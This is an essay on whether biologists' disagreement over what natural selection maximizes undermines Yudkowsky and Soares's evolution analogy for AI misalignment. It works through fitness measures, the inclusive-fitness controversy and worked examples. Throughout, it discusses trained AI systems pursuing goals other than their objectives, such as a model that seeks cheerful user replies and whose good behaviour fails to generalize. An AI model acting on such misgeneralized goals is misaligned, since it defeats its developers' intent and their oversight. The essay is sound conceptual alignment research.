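# Does biologists' disagreement about what fitness is weaken the evolution analogy for AI misalignment?

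## The evolution analogy and the terms it uses

The evolution analogy is an argument about artificial intelligence that uses human beings as evidence. Natural selection favoured the human ancestors who left the most descendants, yet people today use contraception, and many have one child or none. Developers train AI systems by a process that partly resembles natural selection, since it keeps changes that produce better results. Proponents infer that a very capable AI may likewise pursue something other than what its developers trained it for. AI safety researchers call such a system misaligned.

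The best-known proponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the analogy a chapter. Part of its appeal is that it seems to need so little biology: everyone knows that evolution has to do with reproduction, and everyone knows what a condom is for. The biology is less settled than that. Birch, in *Fitness maximization*, observes that evolutionary ecologists often take it for granted that natural selection maximizes fitness, but biologists dispute what the maximand is and whether there is one at all. (A maximand is the quantity that something maximizes, or behaves as if it were maximizing.)

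### Selection, fitness and training

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* illustrates natural selection with a herd of deer. Some deer run faster than others and escape more predators. Other things being equal, the faster deer leave more offspring, which tend to inherit their speed, so the herd's average speed rises over the generations.

Organisms inherit genes, which can come in several forms called alleles. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala (2023) gives the example of a breeder who owns 100 moths and prefers pale ones. In this example, a single gene sets the colour, with a light allele and a dark allele, and every moth carries two copies of the gene. Thirty-six moths have two light copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, so the light allele makes up 120 of the 200 copies,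 or 60%. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one and half of those with none. The 80 parents have 160 copies between them, 108 of them light, so the light allele's share in the next generation averages 67.5%. Biologists call this kind of shift gene-frequency change. The light allele spread because its carriers were more likely to breed, not because any moth's genes were altered. The numbers would be the same if predation by birds, rather than the breeder, had determined which moths bred.

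Fitness measures this kind of success, in several versions. For an individual, the simplest is lifetime reproductive success, the number of offspring it raises to adulthood. For a genotype, meaning a particular combination of alleles, absolute fitness is the factor by which the number of carriers changes each generation. In another of Sotala's examples, pale moths in a sooty city have 300 offspring each, of which 1% survive to breed, giving an absolute fitness of 3. An allele for dark colouring raises survival to 1.33%, giving a fitness of 4. If the two types start out equally common, the pale moths' share of the population falls from half to little more than a tenth in seven generations, even though their number triples every generation. Because of cases like this, biologists often use relative fitness, which is absolute fitness divided by a reference value such as the population average.

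AI writers usually use inclusive fitness, which also counts help to kin, and they tend to call it "inclusive genetic fitness", or IGF. To calculate it, biologists count an individual's own offspring, leave out those that exist only because others helped, and add the individual's effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely related they are. Suppose a woman raises two children unaided and helps her sister raise two more than she otherwise would have. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so the woman's inclusive fitness is 2 + (½ × 2) = 3. The two extra children don't count toward her sister's inclusive fitness.

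The corresponding term in machine learning is the training objective, the score by which a learning algorithm adjusts an AI model. A current model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what output follows from a given input. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes how the weights start out random. After each output, an automated procedure adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether it made the correct answer more or less probable, and repeats this billions of times. The procedure lowers the score when it measures error, which engineers call a loss, and raises it when it measures success, which they call a reward. The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. Cold Takes' *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes a cruder, related method that is easier to picture, which starts with a random strategy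 for tic-tac-toe, changes a handful of moves, keeps the new version if it beats the old one, and repeats.

### The argument in steps

With those terms, the analogy comes to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Natural selection shaped humans for one quantity, inclusive fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive fitness. They use contraception, for instance.
3. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respect that matters: both processes adjust a system according to its results, and neither writes a goal into it.
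4. Therefore, training an AI on an objective gives no assurance that the AI will pursue that objective, least of all once it has options that it lacked in training.

Sotala's summary of the argument leaves out the third premise, which the argument needs to extend its conclusion from humans to machines. The dispute among biologists matters for the first premise and, through it, for the second, because it is hard to check whether people pursue a quantity without knowing what that quantity is.

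Yudkowsky's version appears in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list, hosted by MIRI, of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In point 15, Yudkowsky says humans broke with the "outer loss function" of inclusive reproductive fitness when many technologies, including contraception, arrived in one burst. They had not done so when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system can likewise look well aligned for a long time and then fail in many ways at nearly the same moment. Point 16 states that "Humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness", from which Yudkowsky concludes that training hard on an exact loss function doesn't give the trained system that function as its goal.

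Yudkowsky calls the quantity inclusive reproductive fitness in point 15, inclusive genetic fitness in point 16 and relative inclusive reproductive fitness in point 21. This may just be loose wording in an essay about something else, but the word "relative" changes what is being measured. If fitness is measured relative to the population average, then the population's average relative fitness is always exactly one, whether the population is growing or shrinking.

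Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that being able to reason about fitness did not make humans act for its sake. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They could not do either for the sake of fitness, because they cannot follow the reasoning that connects these acts to it. Humans can follow that reasoning but still don't eat or have sex because of it. They invent condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate their fitness instead. Soares adds in a footnote that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not to replace their drives with explicit fitness-maximizing.

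Both writers offer an explanation for that asymmetry, without which the analogy would be little more than a single example. A wrong belief leads to wrong predictions, and in any setting those errors can be used to correct it. Many different kinds of training therefore push a mind towards the same skills of accurate thinking. Nothing comparable corrects a goal that produced good results in training but would produce bad ones elsewhere. Soares therefore expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities begin to carry over to domains far outside its training while its good behaviour does not.

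The book's chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" draws heavily on examples about food. As AI Frontiers summarizes it, prehistoric people who sought out energy-rich food were likelier to survive, but selection produced a liking for the taste of sugar. Their descendants invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and contains no energy. A passage quoted in the hostile *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies the pattern to AI. Gradient descent trains a model to act as a helpful assistant and happens to produce internal machinery that steers it towards, for example, cheerful replies from users. The model does not care about cheerfulness itself, and a smarter successor could invent interactions that suit the same machinery better than any cheerful user did. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the two processes differ. Their online supplement to the book, *Deep Differences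 Between AIs and Evolved Species*, points out that natural selection has to build a whole brain from a small genome and favours simple solutions much more sharply than gradient descent does.

### Behaviour and motive

People often shorten all this to the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. The title of a 2023 dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, puts the claim as a question. The claim combines two questions that have different kinds of answer.

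The first question is whether human behaviour maximizes the quantity, or comes close to it. We can answer that by counting children, nieces and gene copies, regardless of what people were thinking. The second is whether humans want the quantity. A man who sells sperm to pay his rent may score very high on it without wanting it at all. A couple who cannot conceive may long for a baby, but wanting a child is not the same as wanting inclusive fitness. Sotala lists separate human desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, each of which people can have for its own sake. Together these desires produced a lot of fitness, but none of them is a desire for fitness.

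In *AGI Ruin*, point 15 is about behaviour and point 16 is about motive. Point 15 dates the failure to the arrival of modern technology, which only makes sense for behaviour. No ape or early human ever wanted inclusive fitness, so a failure of motive would have existed from the start. Because point 16 is about motive, it would hold even if every couple had eight children.

The claims about behaviour and motive also need different evidence. Testing the claim about behaviour takes fertility figures and a decision about what to count. For motive, Soares proposes a thought experiment in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). Someone offers to kill you now and use your atoms to build an entity that will promote your particular genes as hard as those atoms can. Anyone who wanted inclusive fitness above all else should find this about the best offer imaginable. Most people will find it appalling,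 and they can tell that they do without a textbook definition of fitness.

For AI, both behaviour and motives matter. Bad behaviour would do the harm, and motives help predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested. In one passage of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list what an AI gets trained to do, the motives that develop inside it and how it acts on them once it has more power. They deny that any of these has a simple, predictable relationship to what the developers intended. The startup Mechanize quotes this passage in a critical essay, which S.K. reposted as *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*.

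### A weak version and a strong one

The analogy is used to support claims of different strengths. In the comments under Sotala's post, Sotala distinguished two versions. The weak version, which Sotala accepts, is that selecting for X can produce an agent that pursues something other than X. A drive that once served a purpose keeps operating after circumstances change, whether or not it still serves that purpose, so an AI that does what its developers want in one setting may not do so in another. The strong version, which Sotala rejects, is that the resulting behaviour will by default depart so far from X that an observer could hardly recognize X in it. Sotala added that it didn't matter whether any particular author had meant the strong version, since readers were coming away with it.

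People do argue for the strong version, though. The book, as quoted in the review, calls the preferences of a mature AI "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares described how a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them became a big one when technology supplied Oreos and Doritos. The weak version is enough for Point 16, whose stated target is the hope that optimizing for a simple concept yields an AI that wants exactly that concept.

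A single example can establish that something is possible, which is all the weak version requires, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens by default. Yudkowsky grants that humans are "our one data point" and replies that it deserves great weight, as the only observed case in which an outer process of optimization produced a general intelligence. Even with that weight, the strong version needs a fixed point from which to measure a departure and call it very large. Sotala argued in the same comments that the strong version therefore requires evolution to have optimized consistently for one coherent thing. Otherwise, the odd assortment of things that modern people care about might show only that evolution never had a single target.

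If biologists cannot say what natural selection maximizes, what did it train humans on?

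## What biologists disagree about when they ask what selection maximizes

Biologists can describe in detail how selection changes a population. They disagree about which quantity best summarizes that change, whether that quantity belongs to a gene, an organism or a line of descent, and whether selection maximizes any quantity at all. A biologist can take a side in one of these disputes without having a view on the others.

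### Five candidates

For one individual, lifetime reproductive success is a plain count of offspring. For a type of individual, biologists use the expected count, and Kimbrough (1980), in *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, gives the usual formula for species with two parents:

W = ½ × (1 × P₁ + 2 × P₂ + 3 × P₃ + …)

W is the fitness of the type, and P₁, P₂ and so on are the probabilities that a member of it has one offspring, two offspring, etc. The formula includes a half because each child has two parents. It uses the expected number of offspring so that luck doesn't affect fitness. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it breeds, the twins still had the same fitness. But the formula counts only one generation of offspring, so a "grandchildless" gene in fruit flies can raise a fly's fitness even though it leaves the fly's offspring sterile.

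The British biologist William Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. As a formula, it is:

IF = n − h + r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …

Here n is the number of the individual's own adult offspring, and h is the number of those that exist only because others helped, which is subtracted so that no child is counted twice. b₁ is the number of extra offspring that one relative raises because of this individual, and r₁ is their relatedness (½ for full siblings, ¼ for half-siblings, ⅛ for cousins). Each additional relative adds another term, and harm counts as negative help.

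For gene-frequency change, the standard tool is an equation that George Price published in 1970. The philosopher of biology Jonathan Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, sets it out in a form equivalent to this:

Change in p̄ = Cov(w, p) / w̄ + E(w × Δp) / w̄

Here p is an allele's share of the copies of a gene in one individual, which for a moth can be 0, ½ or 1, and p̄ is the average of p over the population. An individual's number of offspring is w, with average w̄. Cov(w, p) is the covariance of w and p, which is positive when individuals with more of the allele tend to have more offspring. E is an average over individuals, and Δp is the difference in p between a parent and its offspring. If there is no mutation and both alleles have an equal chance of being passed on, the term with Δp averages zero, and the covariance accounts for all of the change in p̄.

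The breeder's moths from the previous section illustrate the calculation. Every breeding moth has the same expected number of offspring, so the chance of breeding can stand in for w: 1 for moths with two light copies, ¾ for moths with one and ½ for moths with none. The average of w × p is 0.54, the average w is 0.8 and the average p is 0.6. The covariance is therefore 0.54 − (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.06. Dividing that by the average w gives 0.075, the rise from 60% to 67.5%. Gene-frequency change is an odd thing for selection to maximize, though, because the other alleles lose whatever share one allele gains, so there is no total for selection to increase.

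Ecologists often use invasion fitness, which Metz, Nisbet and Geritz set out in 1992. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*, define it in effect as:

ρ = E[ln(N(t + 1) / N(t))]

N(t) is the number of carriers of a rare new variant in year t, ln is the natural logarithm, and E is an average over good and bad years. The established type has already filled the available space. If ρ is above zero, the variant tends to spread.

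In 1953 the geneticist John Thoday defined fitness as the probability of having any living descendants after a very long time, which he put at 100 million years. In symbols, Thodayan fitness is P(N(T) > 0), where N(T) is the number of descendants after time T, so one surviving descendant counts as much as ten billion. Thoday meant the measure for groups whose members will one day share descendants, rather than for individuals.

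Conrad Waddington objected that a change of climate could alter an animal's Thodayan fitness long after its death. Kimbrough doubts this because Thodayan fitness is a probability that depends on the present state of the world. Later events don't change it, just as drawing a royal flush doesn't change the odds of having drawn one. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Francisco Ayala complained, more damagingly, that nobody can estimate this probability.

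### How much the choice matters

These measures can rank the same two types differently. An organism that produces 0.2 offspring a day and has a death rate of 0.1 a day leaves an average of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 offspring in its life, and its line grows at a rate of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 a day. A second type with both rates doubled has the same lifetime reproductive success, but its line grows twice as fast. After a disaster that empties the habitat, the faster-growing type will take over.

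Smith and colleagues give an example with larger consequences, in which seeds can either germinate or lie dormant. A dormant seed has a 95% chance of surviving the year. A seed that germinates yields 2.25 new seeds on uncrowded ground, except in a drought, when it yields none. Droughts come one year in 20.

With those figures, a plant type whose seeds always germinate multiplies by 2.25 in a good year and by 0 in a drought, an average of about 2.14. A type with half its seeds dormant multiplies by 1.6 in a good year and by 0.475 in a drought, an average of about 1.54. The always-germinating type has more expected offspring over one year, but a single drought wipes it out. Its invasion fitness is therefore minus infinity, the logarithm of zero, while the half-dormant type's is about 0.41. Giving up some average success to avoid ruin is called bet-hedging.

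The argument so far favors invasion fitness, but a new mutation with a positive growth rate can still be lost by chance while it is rare. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a mutation with a small advantage s has a probability of about 2s of becoming established. More generally, the probability is about 2s/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of offspring. With a variance of 1, a mutation that raises expected offspring by 2% has only a 4% chance. Two mutations with the same average advantage can have quite different chances of becoming established if one makes the number of offspring more variable.

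Smith and colleagues found that the germination rate that gives a new mutant line its best chance of survival is lower than the rate that gives it the fastest long-run growth. They then simulated evolution in small steps, with 50,000 runs for each germination rate. When the simulations included chance losses, the plants evolved to germinate less than invasion fitness predicted. The researchers used tiny populations of about 25 to 80 plants to exaggerate the role of chance, so little can be inferred about real meadows from the size of the gap. The cause of the gap is more general, because every new mutation starts in a single individual, however large the population.

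### Whose fitness it is

Smith and colleagues conclude that long-run success is a property of a lineage, by which they mean all the gene copies descended from one mutation. A single seed either germinates or doesn't, so a tendency to germinate 60% of the time shows up only across many seeds and years.

Hamilton thought of inclusive fitness as a property of one organism. As Birch (2017) points out in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, others who use the concept disagree. David Queller attaches it to a trait or strategy, and Erol Akçay and Jeremy Van Cleve attach it to a lineage. This disagreement affects the claim that a woman with no children has failed to maximize her inclusive fitness, because the claim assumes that an individual can have inclusive fitness. If only alleles or lineages can have it, the claim must be restated before anyone can check it.

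### Four things "maximize" could mean

Even if biologists agreed on how to measure fitness, they could still disagree about what selection does to it. In the earlier of the two papers, Birch distinguishes four claims about this. The claims differ in whose fitness they concern and in whether they describe where evolution stops or which direction it moves.

| | Where evolution stops | Which way it moves |
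|---|---|---|
| The population's average fitness | MAX-A: a population is stable if and only if its average fitness is at a maximum | MAX-B: selection reliably pushes average fitness up |
| Each organism's own fitness | MAX-C: a population is stable if and only if every organism does the best it can for its own fitness | MAX-D: selection reliably pushes the population towards that state |

MAX-A and MAX-B hold in simple models, where one gene affects survival, mating is random and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. They can fail if any of these conditions is not met. In 1964 Patrick Moran built a model with two genes in which selection lowers mean fitness. Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, so an allele that worked well with a parent's other genes can work less well with the offspring's. Fisher's theorem, which people often cite in support of MAX-B, covers only part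 of the change in mean fitness.

Average fitness can also fall for a reason unrelated to reshuffling. Suppose unrelated animals meet in random pairs, and each would raise three offspring if left alone. An animal that shares its food raises one fewer offspring, and its partner raises three more. Two sharers raise five each. An animal that keeps its food while its partner shares raises six, and the partner raises two. Whatever its partner does, an animal raises one more offspring by keeping its food, so keepers take over a population of sharers and the average falls from five to three.

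MAX-C holds in this example. Once everyone keeps, no animal could do better by sharing, since a lone sharer raises only two. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. MAX-C is also closest to what AI writers seem to mean when they say evolution optimized humans for something, because it concerns what individuals do.

It has counterexamples of its own, and the best known is sickle-cell anaemia in humans. People with one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist malaria, while people with two copies have severe anaemia. Suppose that, where malaria is common, fitness is 1 with one copy, 0.8 with none and 0 with two. Selection then keeps the allele at one sixth of all copies of the gene. About 69% of newborns have no copy of the allele, 28% have one and 3% have two. Average fitness is as high as random mating allows, so MAX-A holds, yet 72% of newborns lack the best genotype. Even parents who each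 have one copy have some children with none or two.

Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" offers a way to keep MAX-C. A streetcar makes many temporary stops before the last one, and an evolving population may likewise stay for a long time at a point that depends on genetic detail. Eventually a mutation arises that lets the population move on. In the sickle-cell case, this mutation would give malaria resistance without the anaemia. The final stop is a Nash equilibrium. Birch accepts the reasoning but points out that it works only if the environment in fact stayed the same for long enough and suitable mutations turned up.

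Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, has tried to get further with pure mathematics. His Formal Darwinism project links equations for gene frequencies to equations for optimal choice. Birch argues that these links don't establish any of the four claims in a biologically meaningful form. He suggests that biologists stop looking for a universal principle and instead show, trait by trait, that the conditions for maximization held. That seems right, and it means that anyone who says selection maximized something in humans has to show that the conditions held for the trait in question.

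### The case for inclusive fitness, and the attack of 2010

Grafen, Stuart West and Andy Gardner are among the leading defenders of the view that organisms appear designed to maximize inclusive fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, state two conditions that any such quantity must meet. The organism must control it, and selection must favour genes that increase it. A simple count of offspring fails the first condition because it includes offspring that result from others' help, which inclusive fitness excludes.

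Birch gives another reason to prefer inclusive fitness when selection acts over a long time. Selection might shape a complicated social behaviour in three stages, first improving what the animal does for itself, then increasing the help it gives to relatives, and finally letting it give that help while losing fewer offspring of its own. The mutations that spread in the second stage reduce the animal's own offspring, and those that spread in the other two do nothing for its relatives or even harm them, so only inclusive fitness rises at every stage. Birch calls it a criterion for improvement, but notes that selection may improve a trait without ever reaching the best version.

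In August 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist Edward O. Wilson attacked Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness in *The evolution of eusociality*, published in *Nature*. They argued that ordinary models of natural selection, with an exact description of who interacts with whom, are simpler and better. Their test case was eusociality, seen in ants and termites, in which workers mostly don't breed and raise the queen's young instead. Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that Hamilton's theory was like an epicycle, one of the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' orbits. Wilson's involvement gave the attack weight because he had once been one of the theory's main supporters (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*).

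The reply came in March 2011 with 137 signatures. According to Birch and Okasha (2015), the signatories said that the three had misunderstood evolutionary theory and misrepresented the evidence. The number of signatures doesn't settle the dispute, but later replies examined the model itself. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) found that the model's three new conclusions were essentially false and that relatedness does matter to whether eusociality evolves.

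Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused the critics of dubious mathematics and of distorting the 2010 paper. They now said its point was that once relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species become eusocial. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, answered that this follows directly from Hamilton's rule, which says that help to relatives can spread if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Little of the original challenge about insects was therefore left.

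The mathematical objection has lasted better. Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013), in *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, call inclusive fitness "a limited concept" that exists only in a small subset of cases. In a passage that Birch quotes, they also deny that understanding social behaviour requires a universal maximand. Their reason is that Hamilton's method credits each child to an individual, which works only if the effects of different individuals' actions on offspring add up, and often they don't.

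### When effects do not add up

*The Strategic Reference Gene* (Fromhage and Jennions, 2019) gives an example in which two full siblings, A and B, can each help the other. A sibling that helps has one fewer offspring. If only one helps, the other has ten more. If both help, they get in each other's way and neither benefits from the other's help.

| | B helps | B does not help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −1, B: +10 |
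| A does not help | A: +10, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A's help has no single effect on A's inclusive fitness, because the effect depends on whether B also helps. If B doesn't help, A loses one offspring and B gains ten, so the effect is −1 + (½ × 10) = +4. If B does help, helping takes A from +10 to −1 and leaves B at −1, so the effect is −11. If the effects were additive, two helpers would each gain nine offspring. Instead they each lose one, and neither is solely responsible for the missing offspring.

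Interference of this kind is plausible. Birch mentions animals that give alarm calls. A caller reveals its position to nearby predators, so it benefits less when others call.

The example also shows that the +4 can wrongly predict whether a gene will spread. A rare allele that makes its carriers always help dies out, despite the +4. About half the time, a carrier's sibling also has the allele, so both help and both lose one offspring. The rest of the time, the carrier helps alone and loses one offspring, while the ten extra offspring go to a sibling without the allele. But an allele that makes its carriers help only if they are the older sibling does spread, because the two siblings never both help and the carrier's help really is worth +4. The siblings and the payoffs are the same in both cases, but the outcome depends on how the gene works. Fromhage and Jennions attribute some earlier negative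 results to models that left out genes that act only sometimes, including the results in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour* (Okasha and Martens, 2016).

The oldest answer from defenders of inclusive fitness, which goes back to Hamilton, is that evolution mostly works through small changes. Suppose that nobody helps at first, and that a mutation makes siblings help 1% of the time. On average, the helper loses 0.01 offspring and the other sibling gains 0.1. The loss from clashes is 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is negligible. When the new type differs only slightly from the old, the effects are nearly additive, and inclusive fitness gives the right direction of selection. Lehmann and Rousset's 2020 paper *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?* reached a similar conclusion. Under weak selection, each individual appears to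 maximize its own inclusive fitness, but in general the quantity depends on events in earlier generations that no individual controls.

How good this answer is depends on how evolution proceeds. Ronald Fisher argued that it proceeds in small steps. He compared a mutation to a random turn of a microscope's focusing knob, where a tiny turn has an even chance of sharpening the image and a large one will probably overshoot. Motoo Kimura objected that chance eliminates many small improvements, and H. Allen Orr later showed that the early steps towards an optimum tend to be larger than Fisher thought. Birch concludes only that inclusive fitness is a sound measure for the gradual building of complex traits.

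Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, add that inclusive fitness does reach a maximum in some of the awkward models if organisms can mix their behaviours at random. If each sibling helps with probability q, then when A switches from not helping to helping, A's own offspring change by −1 − 10q on average, and B's change by 10 − 10q. With B's offspring weighted by one half, the total is 4 − 15q, which is zero when q is 4/15, or about 27%. At that point neither sibling can raise its inclusive fitness by helping more or less often, so each is doing the best it can, as in MAX-C. The population's average is still below its maximum, because the siblings average about 1.7 extra offspring each and would average about 2.0 if both helped 45% of the time.

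Fromhage and Jennions prefer to change the definition. Their "folk" inclusive fitness, which many textbooks already teach by mistake, counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those due to help:

Folk IF = n + r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …

They argue that Hamilton's subtraction gives absurd results when nobody can breed alone. Suppose two siblings must pair up, one to breed and one to help, and together they raise two offspring. The breeder could have raised neither without the helper, so Hamilton's method subtracts both and the breeder's inclusive fitness is 0, while the helper's is ½ × 2 = 1. Helping looks better, even though the breeder passes on more genes. Under the folk definition, the breeder scores 2 and the helper 1. These biologists expect traits that raise the folk measure to prevail in the long run, because most of an organism's genes benefit when it rises, and selection on the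 rest of the genome tends to suppress the genes that don't.

Wild and West reply that this misreads Hamilton. In their view, the subtraction removes only help that departs from the population's average, because that is the part likely to reflect the shared mutant gene. If every breeder has a helper, that help is still counted. They then calculate the effect of an individual becoming slightly more inclined to help and get −2 + (½ × 2) = −1 per unit of change, so breeding is better after all.

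Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness counts children twice. Suppose siblings help each other, and each act of help means 1 fewer child for the helper and 1.5 more for the sibling. The folk version credits a helper with both the help it gives and the help it receives, so it counts ½ × 1.5 twice and comes out at 1.5 − 1 = +0.5. But the allele for helping would decline, since (½ × 1.5) − 1 = −0.25. Fromhage and Jennions had foreseen this problem, and they address it by comparing the individual's score with what it would have been if that individual alone had not helped. Wild and West agree that this gives the right answer, but say it does so by turning folk inclusive fitness back into ordinary inclusive fitness.

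The two camps therefore predict the same behaviour for the breeders and for simple helping. It is less clear whether they always would, because Fromhage and Jennions claim that their measure works for large, non-additive effects, while Wild and West think it relies on weak selection just as much as Hamilton's does.

### What all sides accept

Birch notes that both camps in the 2010 dispute accept that kin selection happens, meaning that an allele can spread by making its carriers help relatives who also carry it. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019), Levin and Grafen defend inclusive fitness as a way to explain organisms' design, but they call it uncontested that other quantities, such as offspring number, accurately predict gene-frequency change in a wider range of models.

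No one disputes the Price equation either, which is true by arithmetic. If inheritance is fair, an allele's share rises when individuals with more copies of it have more offspring than average, and falls when they have fewer. It doesn't matter whether they owe those offspring to their own efforts or to a sister's help. Mutation, migration and luck also change the share, and a rising share doesn't mean that the population is growing or that its average fitness is going up. Nowak and Grafen would both get 67.5% for the breeder's 100 moths.

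## The view that an unsettled maximand leaves evolution without a defined objective

To call humans misaligned with evolution is to compare what people do with what natural selection trained them on. Critics of the analogy object that nobody has specified what that was. The developers of an AI model can look up its loss function because one of them wrote it, whereas biologists have to reconstruct evolution's, which nobody wrote, and they have come up with several. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky treats inclusive fitness as a very exact and very simple loss function, but the critics think it is neither.

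People who hold this view make three separate arguments. The first is that fitness is a modelling device that biologists define differently for different purposes. The second is that selection favours particular traits, such as pale wings, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. The third is that "gene" can mean either a heritable difference or a piece of DNA. Only the first argument depends on the biologists' dispute, and the other two would still apply if every biologist settled on inclusive fitness.

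### Fitness as a modelling device

Sotala raised the modelling problem in 2022, in a comment on Soares's *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares had written about optimizing apes for inclusive genetic fitness. Sotala asked what it could mean to optimize a species for fitness, when biologists mostly use fitness to compare members of a species. For example, if genotype A multiplies by 1.2 each generation and genotype B by 1.5, geneticists often divide each figure by that of the fittest genotype, which gives B a relative fitness of 1 and A a relative fitness of 0.8.

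Now suppose that B has taken over, so that the population's average relative fitness is 1, and that a mutant, C, appears that multiplies by 2. Relative fitness is now measured against C, so B's drops to 0.75. Nearly every individual is a B, so the average also drops to about 0.75, though no B has fewer offspring than before. As C spreads, the average climbs back to 1, and the next beneficial mutation will lower it again. Selection has replaced A with B and B with C, but the average is no higher than when it started. Sotala concluded that fitness is an abstraction that biologists define to suit their purpose. Evolution can look as if it is optimizing for something without optimizing for any particular thing.

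Absolute fitness would at least reflect the improvement from 1.5 to 2. But no population can keep doubling. Once food or space runs out, its absolute fitness falls back to about 1, however many improvements selection has made.

Work by specialists supports the suspicion about definitions. Smith and colleagues separate "assigned" fitness, which summarizes the births, deaths and growth that a modeller expects now, from "derived" fitness, which forecasts a type's long-term fate. The forecast depends on further assumptions about chance, migration and how organisms alter their surroundings, so two modellers can agree on every birth and death and still derive different fitnesses. In *The Confusions of Fitness* (2004), André Ariew and Richard Lewontin find a deeper split. Darwin's fitness is how well an organism suits its conditions of life, while the numbers in population genetics describe rates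 of reproduction. Ariew and Lewontin argue that these are distinct concepts from distinct explanatory schemes, with no common scale. If so, anyone who says that selection trained humans on fitness should explain which concept they mean.

Doulcier, Takacs and Bourrat (2020), in *Taming fitness*, quote the ecologist Stephen Stearns's joke definition of fitness as "something that everyone understands but no one can define precisely". They worry that if biologists may pick among inconsistent definitions for convenience, two of them could watch the same population, know all the relevant facts, and reach incompatible conclusions about whether selection is happening. The seed example in the previous section comes close to such a case, since one plant has more expected offspring and the other has higher invasion fitness.

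Agreeing on one definition of fitness would not solve the problem, as Doulcier and colleagues show with a game. Suppose a red coin lands heads 90% of the time and a blue coin 10%, and a player earns a point for every head. If a die picks the coin before each toss, the player's long-run average is 0.5 points per toss. If the die picks one coin for the whole game, the long-run average is either 0.9 or 0.1. The coins stand for a pale forest and a sooty one, and the player for a moth whose colour hides it in only one of them. Averaging the moth's success over both forests gives a good forecast if factories keep opening and closing. If one factory opens and the soot never clears, the average is a poor forecast, because half of it comes from a pale forest that the moth's descendants will never live in.

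Measuring fitness over a period so long that every change eventually reverses doesn't solve the problem, because of mutation. Over enough generations, pale moths have dark descendants and dark moths have pale ones, so the growth rates of the two lines converge and the measure no longer separates them. Doulcier and colleagues give the extreme case of mammals and cyanobacteria, the microbes that oxygenated the atmosphere some 2.4 billion years ago. On a timescale long enough to reverse even that change, a mammal and a cyanobacterium have the same fitness.

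This seems to me the most serious modelling problem, because the analogy tends to treat human evolution as one long training run on a single quantity. Yudkowsky's version spans 50,000 years and includes the arrival of farming, which changed the human environment more or less permanently.

Doulcier and colleagues still use fitness. They recommend invasion fitness, measured over periods short enough that mutation hardly matters, and they describe longer stretches of evolution by linking the results in sequence. A defender of the analogy can accept that, because selection did not depend on a forecast across 50,000 years. In each generation some people left more children than others, which was enough to shift the allele shares. But the defender loses a single total at the end against which to measure how far modern humans fall short. The strong version of the analogy needs either such a total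 or a reason to judge people by the current generation's fitness alone.

If biologists agreed on what fitness is, two observers could no longer reach opposite verdicts by using different definitions. But the problem with the coins would remain, because it arises for any single number that averages over environments.

The blogger tailcalled extends the doubt beyond humans in *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, arguing that what evolution selected for depends on how much weight each organism gets, since bacteria or trees arguably make up more of life than people do. One commenter's summary of the debate has Yudkowsky or Soares answering with a puzzled "Huh?" The puzzlement is fair, because the analogy concerns what selection did to one lineage that became intelligent, which doesn't depend on how many trees there are.

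### Selection for traits

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala uses the example of the breeder's 100 moths, in which the light allele rises from 60% to 67.5% of the copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the 120 light copies give rise to 5,400 and the 80 dark copies to 2,600. The light allele's fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark allele's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. But the breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was aiming at high fitness and that paleness happened to help.

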